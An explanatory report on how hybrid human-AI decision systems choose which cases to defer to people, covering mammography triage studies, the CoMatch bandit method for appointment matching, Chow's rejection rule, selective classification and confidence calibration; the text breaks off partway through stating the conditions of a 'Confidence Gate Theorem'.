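# Choosing which decisions an AI system should defer to people, and not only how many

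## What it means to defer a decision to a person

A hybrid decision-support system divides a stream of cases between a machine-learning model and a person. Deferral means passing a case to the person, who makes the decision instead of the model. Such systems read medical scans, screen online purchases for fraud and sort messages on internet forums, where there are more cases than trained people have time to handle. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide both how many cases go to people and which ones.

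### One scan from start to finish

In standard double reading for breast-cancer screening, for example, two radiologists look at each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands designed a system to take over part of this reading, described in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They used half of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht to set the system's thresholds and the other half to test it. The study didn't affect any woman's care because it used only past examinations.

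One of those records belongs to a 67-year-old woman. Her mammograms are the features, meaning the information about a case that goes into the model. The model's prediction was a malignancy score of 40, which was below the cut-off for recall. If no radiologist had been involved, she would have received a clear result.

The model also produced an uncertainty of 0.86. The higher the uncertainty, the lower the model's confidence score, which is its own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Verboom's team computed the uncertainty as an entropy, which is highest when a probability is one half and shrinks as the probability nears 0 or 1.

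Next came the deferral rule, which sends each case either to the model or to a person. In this system, the rule compares the uncertainty with a fixed limit. If the uncertainty is below the limit, the model's prediction of "normal" or "recall" stands. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan as usual. Here the uncertainty was 0.86, which was over the limit. Both radiologists had given the right breast a code that calls for more imaging, so the final decision was to recall her. She had an invasive cancer that the model alone would have missed.

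The same rule fails on another record. For a woman of 52 with a malignancy score of 30, the model's answer was "normal". Its uncertainty was 0.57, low enough for that answer to stand, but she had an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts. In the original screening, one radiologist had seen nothing and the other had seen something suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration. According to RSNA, hers was the only cancer found at screening that the model would have missed under the hybrid strategy.

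The model was wrong about both women, but their uncertainty scores differed. The rule had to use those scores before anyone knew the outcome.

### Loss, expected error and the deferral rule

A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was once the truth is known. The simplest version assigns 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, so the average loss over many cases is the error rate. Other versions assign a higher loss to a missed cancer than to a needless recall.

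The loss on a new case is unknown when the system decides whether to defer, but a designer can try to estimate the expected error, which is the average loss over all cases with the same features. Both the model and the person have an expected error on each case. The person's is harder to estimate because two people can look at the same scan and disagree, as the radiologists did over the woman of 52. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) therefore treats the human answer as a random draw from the answers that different experts might give. It proves, for squared error, that replacing those varied answers with their average gives a biased estimate of the whole system's performance.

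Their notation is compact. Write *x* for the features of a case, *y* for the truth, *m(x)* for the model's answer, *h* for the person's answer and *ℓ* for the loss. The deferral rule is a function *π(x)* that equals 1 when the person decides and 0 when the model does. The expected loss of the whole system is then

$$L(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\pi(x))\,\ell(m(x),y) + \pi(x)\,\ell(h,y)\big]$$

The system's loss is an average over all cases, counting the model's loss on each case it keeps and the person's loss on each case it defers. Mistakes the model would have made on deferred cases don't count, nor do mistakes the person would have made on cases the model kept.

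The deferred set is all cases with *π(x)* = 1, and the deferral rate is its share of all cases. In the Dutch system the model was certain about 38% of examinations, so the deferral rate was about 62%. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the deferred set than other women screened.

Papers use different terms for these ideas. Okati and colleagues call the deferral rule a triage policy and the deferral rate the level of triage. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of hybrid systems by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), uses "rejector" for a rule that makes the model abstain and "coverage" for the share of cases the model keeps, which is one minus the deferral rate.

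The formula as written doesn't account for information that the person often has and the model lacks. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the human decision-maker extra data, such as the results of further medical tests, and restricts the deferral rule to the model's inputs. The rule therefore has to predict whether the extra data will help on a given case without using that data.

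### Better than either alone

The usual aim of deferring decisions to people is complementarity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) defines this as decisions that are, in expectation, better than those made by either the person or the model alone.

Deferring some decisions to a person can produce better results than the person achieves alone, even when the model is less accurate than the person. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral on German mammograms. On data from two screening sites that the model had never seen, a single radiologist caught 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The model alone caught 84.6% and cleared 91.3%. When the model settled only the scans it was confident about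 and the radiologist read the rest, the combined system beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on cancers caught and by 1.0 point on healthy women cleared. A model that is worse on average can still be better on a subset of cases, and the deferral rule has to identify that subset. However, Vara, the company that built the model, paid for the study and employed several of its authors, and the only cancers in the test data were ones that screening had already found.

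The Dutch system did not reach complementarity in this sense and was not really built for it. Its recall rate (23.6 per 1,000 examinations) and cancer detection rate (6.6 per 1,000) were about the same as those of two radiologists (23.9 and 6.7), but it required less human work. Deferral can be used to reduce errors or to reduce human work at the same error rate, and anyone who claims that a hybrid system "works" needs to specify which.

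### Deferral is not advice

In many systems that people describe as human-AI collaboration, the model only gives advice. A person looks at its answer and decides every case, so the system defers nothing. Punzi and colleagues similarly distinguish human oversight, where a person accepts or rejects each prediction, from abstaining systems, where either the model or the person makes each prediction, but not both.

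Mammography has examples of both deferral and advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists acting as second readers saw the marks that a first reader, either a colleague or an AI model, had left on the images of 220 women. They could validate the marks, dismiss them or add their own. This was advice, because a radiologist decided every case. A review from the same year, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, lists three ways to use a model in double reading: as an independent second reader, as triage, and as an overlay of marks shown to both radiologists. Triage is deferral and the overlay is advice. The independent second reader is neither, because the model and a radiologist both read the scan and someone must resolve their disagreements.

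The difference between pure deferral and advice matters mostly because it changes what the person's expected error means. Under pure deferral, a designer can estimate that error from records of people working unaided. Leibig and colleagues relied on this in a simulation that withheld the model's classification from the radiologist on referred scans. They also treated the model's confident answers as automatic, so they did not have to guess how radiologists would react to them. Under advice, the person's error depends on what the model has just shown them, and people both over-trust and under-trust models. Punzi and colleagues report a pilot study in which legal experts worked a faulty system's recommendations into their decisions even though the recommendations rested on irrelevant or random factors.

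In practice, deferral is often combined with advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud detection at online merchants, where a model handles most purchases and human analysts review a small fraction, say the hardest 5%. This is deferral, but the analysts also see the model's score for these purchases, so they get advice as well.

Some methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model learns to specialise in the cases it will keep. Leitão and colleagues point out that such a model is useless on the cases it passes on, which are the cases where an analyst would want its opinion. The system is also brittle, because if the analysts are away for a day, the model cannot competently decide those cases for them.

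### How many cases, and which

The formula from Okati and colleagues caps the deferral rate at some number *b*. Choosing *b* determines how many cases people should decide, and choosing *π* under that cap determines which ones.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (2022) shows the effect of changing how many decisions are deferred to people. An AI system gave each of 122,969 Norwegian screening examinations a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Ordinary double reading had found cancer in 0.61% of them. If radiologists had read only the examinations with scores of 6 and above, their reading volume would have halved and the detection rate would have been 0.60%. If they had read only those with a score of 10, the detection rate would have been 0.53%. Both scenarios rank the examinations in the same order and differ only in the cut-off.

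Varying the selection means keeping the number of deferred cases fixed and changing which cases are deferred. Suppose that a model errs on 10 of 100 scans and a radiologist errs on one in ten of the scans they read, whichever scans those are. Two rules each defer 20 scans, a deferral rate of 20%. If the first rule defers all 10 of the scans the model gets wrong, the model makes no errors on the rest and the radiologist makes 2, for a total of 2. If the second rule defers none of those 10, the model makes 10 errors and the radiologist makes 2, for a total of 12. The model or the radiologist alone would make 10 errors, so the first rule is far better than using either alone, while the second is worse and still requires the radiologist to read a fifth of the scans. Deferring 20 scans at random would leave 8 + 2 = 10 errors on average, no better than not deferring at all.

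The Dutch and Norwegian schemes differ in how they handle a scan that looks very suspicious and about which the model is very sure. The Norwegian scenarios send it to radiologists because its score is high, whereas under the Dutch rule the model recalls the woman by itself because its uncertainty is low. The two schemes would therefore defer different sets of scans even if their deferral rates were the same.

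Often the number of decisions a system can defer is fixed. A fraud team, for example, can review only as many purchases as its analysts have time for, so it can improve only the choice of which purchases to review.

Deferring the cases where the model is least sure can do more harm than letting the model decide, because the person may be even worse at them. In a hypothetical example from Madras and colleagues, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are more biased against a group of patients than the model's, the system should probably defer fewer of that group's cases.

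A 2025 paper by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues presents CoMatch, a system for matching tasks, in which somebody assigns people to limited places such as appointment slots. CoMatch tunes the number of assignments it leaves to a person and lets the model's confidence scores determine the rest. The paper ends by proposing future strategies that consider "which decisions to defer, rather than simply how many", and this report takes its wording of the contrast from that remark.

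The general question of which decisions to defer was not new. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) had already argued, using photographs of the eye, that automation includes deciding which instances of a task to automate. By 2024, Punzi and colleagues had selected 53 papers on learning to defer for their survey. Most of that work treats each case as separate from the others, but in a matching task, once the model gives a slot to one patient, the person can no longer give it to another.

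## Setting the number of cases to defer

Under many deferral rules, the designer first decides how much work people will do. The system then defers enough cases to make up that amount, starting with those on which the model is least confident.

A staffing quota sets the number of deferred cases to what the reviewers can handle. If two analysts can each review 50 purchases a day, the system defers the 100 purchases with the lowest confidence scores, whether 2,000 or 4,000 come in that day. A target coverage instead sets the share of cases the model should keep. For a target of 95%, the designer finds the confidence score that 95% of past cases exceeded, and the model keeps every new case above that score. The number of deferred cases then rises and falls with the total, and the share drifts if new cases are harder than the old ones. In a threshold sweep, the designer tries many cut-offs on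 past or simulated cases, records the human workload and the errors at each, and picks the one with the best trade-off.

### A threshold sweep under a review budget

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a threshold sweep for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two database records refer to the same person. The model gives each case a probability *p* that the answer is yes. The system answers "no" when *p* is below a lower threshold and "yes" when it is above an upper one, and it sends everything in between to a human reviewer. The designer states how many cases people can review, and the sweep finds the pair of thresholds that performs best without exceeding that number.

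If the model's probabilities are right, its chance of error on a case is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A reviewer who never errs removes that much expected error. To get the most correct answers from a fixed number of reviews, the system should therefore defer the cases where *p* is closest to 0.5. The best cases to defer are different if the goal is a high F1, a score that combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. The best cut-off for F1 is never above 0.5 and is usually lower, so the band of cases worth reviewing shifts and may not be symmetrical.

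Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases per run, with most probabilities near 0 or 1. They tried 30 values for each threshold, or 900 pairs, and ran the simulation 100 times for each pair. When people reviewed 20% of cases, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93. The simulated probabilities imply an F1 of about 0.88 without review, so review added roughly 0.05. Reviewing more cases raised F1 further, but each additional case added less.

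The amount of review needed to reach a given F1 also depended on the mix of cases. A little review was enough when most probabilities were near 1, but the same F1 took much more when most were near 0. The two sets of probabilities are mirror images, so the model's predictions were equally certain in both. The difference arises because F1 gives no credit for correct "no" answers. A designer who counted all correct answers would need the same amount of review in both settings.

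The sweep rests on two strong assumptions: that reviewers are always right and that the model's probabilities are calibrated. If reviewers are always right, extra review can never do harm, and cost is the only reason to stop. Muric and Minton also ran the procedure on their company's own record-matching system and report an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. But they had no true labels for those pairs, so they calculated the F1 from the model's probabilities, assuming these were correct. An overconfident model would have produced an equally high F1. They describe the exercise as a demonstration that the procedure runs, not as an evaluation.

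An older paper, *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), trained an algorithm to choose antibiotics, let it defer some patients to their doctors, and varied the deferral rate. As the rate rose, the algorithm's lead over the doctors grew on the patients it still decided for, both in avoiding ineffective treatment and in avoiding second-line drugs. The algorithm had evidently identified the patients for whom it could improve most on the doctors' choices. But a bigger lead on a smaller group can mean less benefit overall. For example, a lead of 10 percentage points on a fifth of patients prevents 2 failures per 100 patients, fewer than the 4 prevented by a lead of 4 points on all patients.

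### Why designers fix the number

These rules are attractive mainly because they are simple. A quota needs only a ranking of cases, which any model with a confidence score can provide, and a manager can change it overnight without retraining anything. The manager also knows before the first case arrives how many hours of human work the quota will require.

These rules also don't require a model of the person. According to the antibiotics paper, one way of adding deferral would have required a model of how clinicians prescribe, "which may be difficult to do". Records of human decisions are often limited, and a hospital with none can still set a quota.

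The drawback is that the rule checks neither the ranking nor the person's performance. Confidence can rank cases wrongly, and a person with 20 cases may do worse on each than a person with 10. A designer who fixes the number from the rota learns nothing about the effect of workload. CoMatch, which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues presented at a workshop on hybrid decision-making in Porto in September 2025, measures overall performance on the task at each number of deferred cases and adjusts the number accordingly.

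### How CoMatch assigns patients to slots

Suppose a clinic has *n* patients and a set of appointment slots, each with a limited number of places. For each patient *i* and slot *r*, a model gives a confidence score *f<sub>r</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)*, which estimates how likely the patient is to attend at that time. CoMatch assigns *n − b* patients and leaves a person to assign the other *b* to the remaining places. Here *b* is a number of patients, whereas in the formula from Okati and colleagues it was a share of cases.

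To make its assignments, CoMatch solves a linear program, which is a standard kind of optimisation problem with a sum to maximise and a list of limits:

$$\max_{v \ge 0} \sum_{i,r} f_r(x_i)\,v_{ir} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r v_{ir} \le 1, \quad \sum_i v_{ir} \le c_r, \quad \sum_{i,r} v_{ir} = n-b$$

The variable *v<sub>ir</sub>* is 1 if patient *i* gets slot *r* and 0 otherwise. No patient can get more than one slot, no slot can take more patients than its capacity *c<sub>r</sub>*, and the program must make exactly *n − b* assignments. Within those limits, it picks the assignments with the highest total confidence. A linear program can return fractions, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that this one always has a best solution in whole numbers, so it never needs to split a patient between two slots.

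Suppose three patients, A, B and C, each need one place, and one place is available on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A scores 0.9 for Monday and 0.8 for Tuesday, B scores 0.85 for Monday, C scores 0.6 for Wednesday, and every other score is 0.5 or lower. With *b* = 1, the program must make two assignments. It gives Tuesday to A and Monday to B, for a total of 1.65, and leaves C to the person. It doesn't give Monday to A, although that is the highest single score, because the total would then be at most 1.5. With *b* = 2, the program makes only one assignment, A on Monday. The person must then place both B and C, with B's best day already taken.

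The program therefore selects the deferred patients by the model's confidence alone, and the only thing that CoMatch learns from human performance is *b*.

### Learning the number by trial

CoMatch treats the search for *b* as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each possible value of *b* is one machine, or arm, and each matching task is one play. The payout is the total number of patients who attend their appointments, whether the algorithm or the person assigned them.

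The player has to balance using the arm that has paid best so far against trying arms that may turn out better. CoMatch does this with UCB1, a well-known algorithm whose name stands for "upper confidence bound". Before each task, it calculates an optimistic estimate for every value of *b* and uses the value with the highest one:

$$\mu(b) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{\nu(b)}}$$

Here *μ(b)* is the average payout at *b* so far, *ν(b)* is the number of times the system has tried *b*, and *T* is the total number of tasks. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With *T* = 2,000, the bonus is 1.23 after 10 tries and 0.39 after 100. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the algorithm is more likely to play an arm if its average is high or it has had few tries. The version in that text works without knowing the total number of plays in advance, whereas CoMatch's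 formula includes it.

The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is regret, the total payout it loses compared with using the best arm from the start. UCB1's regret grows more slowly than the number of tasks, so its average loss per task shrinks towards zero. UCB1 isn't always the best choice in practice. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) compared several bandit algorithms on 1,000 simulated clinical trials. The average number of patients treated successfully was 227.9 with UCB1, 240.7 with a tuned variant, 235.6 with a much simpler rule called epsilon-greedy, and 154.2 with random allocation. The choice of bandit algorithm mattered far less than using one at all, so CoMatch could probably replace UCB1 with another without much change.

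### Testing CoMatch on 800 people

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recruited 856 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and disqualified 56 who failed attention checks. The remaining 800 completed 6,400 matching tasks, making 80,000 decisions in total. Each task had 20 fictional patients and 10 half-day slots from Monday morning to Friday afternoon, with two places in each.

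The algorithm first placed 20 − *b* patients. The participant then placed the other *b* patients using a grid of patients against slots, where darker green meant a higher chance of attending. A running score showed how good the current placement was, so participants could revise it. They had two minutes per task, because the pilot's 90-second limit had left many tasks unfinished. Everyone received £2, and the best 4% received another £8.

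The values of *b* ran from 5 to 20. The researchers left out smaller values because people found those tasks trivial. Each participant did eight tasks in random order, either one for each even value or one for each odd value, which gave about 400 human solutions for each value of *b*.

Across all participants, the average result improved as *b* rose to 18, then declined. The researchers also grouped participants by the quality of their placements and looked for the best *b* in each group. Some participants had run out of time and left patients without a slot, so the researchers did this group analysis twice. In the main analysis, they placed those patients at random in the remaining slots, and in an appendix they left them out, so that those patients added nothing to the result.

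| Participants | Number of people | Best *b*, leftover patients placed at random | Best *b*, leftover patients not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 320 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 160 | 15 | 15 |
| Bottom 40% | 320 | 18 | 10 |

### How large the gain is

The paper plots the gain from CoMatch but does not give a number for it in the text. A rough calculation from the paper's formulas for generating the patients gives an average of about 11 of the 20 patients attending when the algorithm places them alone, compared with about 9 when all 20 are placed at random. The participants working alone did better than the algorithm, and the combination at *b* = 18 did better still.

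At *b* = 18, though, the algorithm places only two of the twenty patients, a deferral rate of 90%. Whatever CoMatch gains over people working alone comes from leaving them two fewer patients to place.

The algorithm picks those two by score. Its model distinguishes patients only by which of three types they belong to, so it gives one score for each type and slot. The highest is 0.71, for the third type on Tuesday afternoon, and the algorithm therefore fills the two Tuesday-afternoon places with patients of that type. An average pool contains seven of them, all with the same score. At the best-performing setting in the study, CoMatch thus chooses arbitrarily among patients of one type.

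### What the result depends on

With the best value of *b*, CoMatch is mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well on average as either the person alone or the algorithm alone. The possible values of *b* include 0, where the algorithm places everyone, and *n*, where the person does, so the best value can't give worse results than either.

The guarantee would still hold if CoMatch picked the deferred patients at random, so it isn't evidence for picking them by confidence. It also allows a tie, which isn't complementarity. For the top performers, the best *b* was 20, so the best system was the person working alone.

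Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately gave participants more information than they gave the algorithm, partly so that they could tune how well it did relative to people. Participants saw the true probability that each patient would attend each slot, while the algorithm's score was the average of that probability over all patients of the same type. These scores are coarse but calibrated, since patients with a score of 0.5 attend half the time, although the researchers call them inaccurate. The study can show what happens when people have more information than the algorithm, but not whether the staff of a real clinic do.

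The participants also did not have to judge any patients. They were given the correct probabilities and had two minutes to solve a placement puzzle by eye. A computer with the same probabilities would have found the best placement at once. The study therefore contains no mistakes like those of a clinic scheduler who misjudges whether a patient will turn up.

The two-minute limit probably explains much of the drop after *b* = 18. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues kept only the participants who had finished every task, the results were close to optimal even at *b* = 20. They suggest instead that larger tasks exceed people's cognitive capacity. If a clinic gave its staff five minutes, the best number might be 20, and CoMatch would then offer no improvement.

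Unfinished tasks also explain why the best *b* was higher for the bottom group than for the middle group. A patient placed at random still has a roughly 0.44 chance of attending, so running out of time lowered people's scores only slightly in the main analysis. When the researchers stopped counting those patients, the best *b* for the bottom group fell from 18 to 10, and participants in that group did substantially worse than the algorithm when working alone. The recommended number for 320 of the 800 people therefore depends on how the researchers scored unfinished tasks.

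The researchers tested the bandit only in simulation. They first collected human solutions for every value of *b*, then simulated 2,000 tasks, each time drawing a recorded solution for the value that UCB1 had chosen. With about 400 solutions for each value, they could have found the best *b* by averaging. A live system would face problems that this simulation avoids. Patients would get worse decisions while it tried out poor values of *b*, the clinic would have to wait to see who attended, and staff might improve with practice or tire. The paper's 95% confidence bands come from running the bandit 100 times on the same recorded solutions, so they don't show how far the peak would move with another 800 people. The comparison of 18 with 20 does at least use the same participants, whereas different people did the tasks for 17 and 19.

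The grouping of participants has a similar weakness. The researchers ranked people by their results on the same tasks they used to find the best *b* for each group. Some people were probably in the top group partly through luck, and a clinic setting *b* for a new employee wouldn't have this ranking. Ranking people on half their tasks and choosing *b* on the other half would be a fairer test.

One sentence in the paper's discussion also gets the direction of the effect wrong. It states that the expected result "decreases" as more decisions go to people, and gives this as a reason to defer according to task size. In the results section, the expected result increases up to *b* = 18 and then declines. The rest of the paper is consistent with the results section, so the sentence is most likely a slip.

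### Why task size is a poor measure of difficulty

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues themselves doubt that the number of patients is the right thing to tune. They argue that the difficulty of a matching task also depends on how the success scores are distributed, how close they are to each other, and how easily a person can tell them apart. Five patients whose squares are all nearly the same shade can be harder to place than ten who each have one dark green square, especially when time is limited. CoMatch learns one *b* for all pools of 20 patients, so it can't defer more patients from an easy pool and fewer from a hard one.

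However, a choice can be hard to make even when a mistake would do little harm. If a patient has a 62% chance of attending on Monday and a 60% chance on Tuesday, a person may well pick the wrong day, but the mistake lowers the chance of attendance by only two percentage points. Close scores matter when many small losses add up, or when people spend so long on them that they run out of time for other cases.

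Their other reason is that the model's confidence scores may be badly calibrated. The scores would then misrepresent how likely patients are to attend, and the algorithm would keep assignments that it should have passed to the person. Tuning *b* can reduce the harm by leaving the algorithm fewer patients to place, but the algorithm will still keep the patients with the highest scores, including any whose scores are badly wrong.

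## Choosing cases by the model's confidence

Quotas, target coverages and threshold sweeps all need a ranking of cases, and the usual ranking is by confidence. C. K. Chow worked out the theory behind this ranking for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. A machine rejects a case when it leaves it to somebody else instead of answering.

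### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and deferring a case costs a fixed amount *c*. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely answer. A model that gives this answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so:

$$\text{expected cost of keeping the case} = 1-p, \qquad \text{cost of deferring it} = c$$

$$\text{defer if } 1-p > c, \text{ which is the same as } p < 1-c$$

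For example, if a wrong decision about a purchase costs a merchant £50 and a review costs £10, then *c* is 0.2 and the system should defer every purchase with *p* below 0.8. At *p* = 0.7, the model's decision would cost 0.3 × £50 = £15 on average, so a review saves £5. At *p* = 0.9, the model's decision would cost £5 on average, which is £5 less than a review.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* = 0.2, the model keeps the case whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

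The cost *c* has to include all the costs that follow deferral, including those of the person's mistakes. If a review takes £8 of an analyst's time and the analyst is wrong about 4% of purchases, the total is £8 + 0.04 × £50 = £10, which again gives *c* = 0.2. Using one fixed *c* therefore assumes that the analyst is equally accurate on all purchases. The rule also works with a cost that varies from case to case, written *c(x)* in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), but then somebody has to estimate it for each case.

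Often nobody can put a number on how bad a deferral is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. A designer can instead set a maximum error rate and let the model keep as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases it keeps (the coverage) and minimise the errors among them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that these two approaches and the one that puts a number on deferral all lead to the same kind of rule. The model keeps a case if its expected error on that case is below a threshold, and defers it if the error is above. To hit the target exactly, the system may have to choose at random which cases at the threshold to keep.

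### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers call prediction with a "don't know" option selective classification. A selective classifier consists of a model that answers and a selection function that accepts or rejects the answer. Its selective risk is the average loss on the cases it keeps. The risk-coverage curve plots this risk against coverage, the share of cases kept, for every possible threshold. The curve leaves out the loss on deferred cases, so it doesn't measure how well the person handles them.

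Geifman and El-Yaniv drew such curves for image classifiers. They measured confidence by the network's highest output, after scaling the outputs to add up to 1. To choose a threshold, they sorted labelled images by confidence and searched for the cut-off that kept the most images while holding an upper bound on the error rate below a target. They set the bound so that the true error rate would stay below it with 99.9% probability. This guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

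One of their networks was right about 93.5% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With a threshold in place, it gave these results on separate test images:

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on images kept |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Each further deferral removes less error. Lowering the target from 6% to 4% defers another 4.7% of all images, and the network was wrong about 44% of them. Lowering it from 2% to 1% defers another 6.1%, and the network was wrong about only 9% of them. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that Chow's 1970 analysis predicts these diminishing returns.

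The network was wrong on about 22% of the extra images deferred when the target was lowered from 3% to 2%. If *c* is 0.2, deferring those images is just worthwhile, but deferring the next group, where the network was wrong on 9%, is not. The designer should therefore stop at a coverage of about 85%.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank cases correctly, so that higher confidence always means a higher chance of being right, and it can be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

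With a fixed quota, the confidence scores only need to rank the cases correctly. Suppose a model's chances of being right on three cases are 95%, 85% and 70%, but its confidence scores are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90. A quota of one correctly defers the third case. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 defers nothing, because every score is above 0.8, even though the third case's expected error of 0.3 exceeds *c*. Setting the threshold directly from *c* therefore requires calibrated scores, at least near the threshold. A designer with labelled cases can instead read the threshold from the risk-coverage curve, which doesn't require calibration.

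Calibrated confidence scores are useful for choosing cases only if they also rank them. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in choosing which cases to defer. CoMatch had a milder version of this problem, since its calibrated scores were identical for all patients of the same type.

Recalibrating a model may therefore leave the deferred set unchanged. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores selects the same cases at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most widely used adjustment, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two classes. In their image experiments, it improved calibration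 but hardly improved the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most.

Some calibration methods even make the choice of cases worse. Histogram binning replaces all scores within a range with a single value, so the system can only choose at random among the cases in that range.

### How well confidence picks out errors

A perfect ranking would put every right answer above every wrong one. A model with 80% accuracy would then make no errors at any coverage up to 80%. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far the accuracy on kept cases falls short of this ideal, averaged over all levels of coverage.

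They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a family of language models, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The average shortfall was 10.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.2 for the larger one, which they take as evidence that greater capacity helps. But the larger model also answered more questions correctly (74.5% against 59.6%), and higher accuracy reduces the shortfall even if the ranking is no better. For a model with accuracy *a*, a random ranking has an average shortfall of −*a* ln *a*, which is about 31 points for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. Compared with that baseline, the larger model's confidence was no better at picking out its mistakes. Ranking by confidence achieved about 65% of the possible improvement over a random ranking in the smaller model and 63% in the larger. On ARC-Challenge, a second set of multiple-choice questions, the figure was about 65% for both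 models.

Results also depended heavily on the questions. For the smaller model, the shortfall was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter, which the researchers identified from how well people and language models agreed. A random ranking has a shortfall of at most 37 points, whatever the model's accuracy, so confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the noisiest questions. Both Gemma models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best systems of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those systems.

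Rabanser and Papernot also describe a check that designers can run on their own models. They trained a small second network to predict an image classifier's mistakes from the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10, this network predicted mistakes no better than the classifier's confidence did. It did better on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on a set of car photographs, so in those cases the classifier contained information about its mistakes that its confidence score missed. The check requires labelled cases but no human decisions.

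### Confident errors

A confidence threshold can catch a mistake that the model makes with high confidence only by also deferring many correct answers. After deferring 21% of the images, the CIFAR-10 network still made about 72 errors per 10,000 images, roughly a ninth of its original total. With a perfect ranking, deferring 6.5% of the images would have removed every error. The Dutch screening system also made a high-confidence mistake when it labelled the 52-year-old woman's early cancer as normal.

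### Groups and classes with unreliable confidence

The model's confidence can be a poor guide for a particular group even when it works well overall. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports tests on five image and text datasets in which models abstained on their least confident predictions. Abstaining could raise average accuracy while widening existing gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the cases the model still decided fell as it abstained more.

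Deferring the cases a model is least confident about can lower its accuracy on the rest if it has learned a misleading shortcut. Suppose a fraud model treats a foreign delivery address as a sign of fraud. Out of 100 honest purchases with foreign addresses, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. It is confident about 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If the system defers the other 50 to analysts, the model's accuracy on the purchases it keeps drops from 60% to 40%. These customers would be better off if analysts instead reviewed the purchases the model is confident about.

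The 2020 paper's remedy is to train the model so that its accuracy is similar across groups before adding deferral. With models trained this way, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

Different answers can also need different thresholds when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off in that case, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a model that is overconfident only when it answers "normal" would need a stricter threshold for that answer. But each threshold requires enough labelled cases of its own, which are hard to find for a rare class.

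### Shifted data and the Confidence Gate Theorem

Confidence scores often become less reliable when new cases differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on images with added noise, blur or fog, and on cancer-detection images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the changes became more severe, ranking cases by confidence fell further short of a perfect ranking, and the classifiers were often confident in wrong answers.

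Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, asks when a stricter confidence threshold is sure to help. His measure is the accuracy on cases whose confidence is at or above the threshold, and he wants this accuracy never to fall as the threshold rises. He states two conditions:

- **C1, rank-accuracy alignment:** if one case has higher confidence than another, its chance of being right is at least as high.
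- **C2, no inversion zones:** for any two confidence levels *a* < *b*, cases with confidence between *a* and *b* are on average no more accurate than cases at *b* or above.

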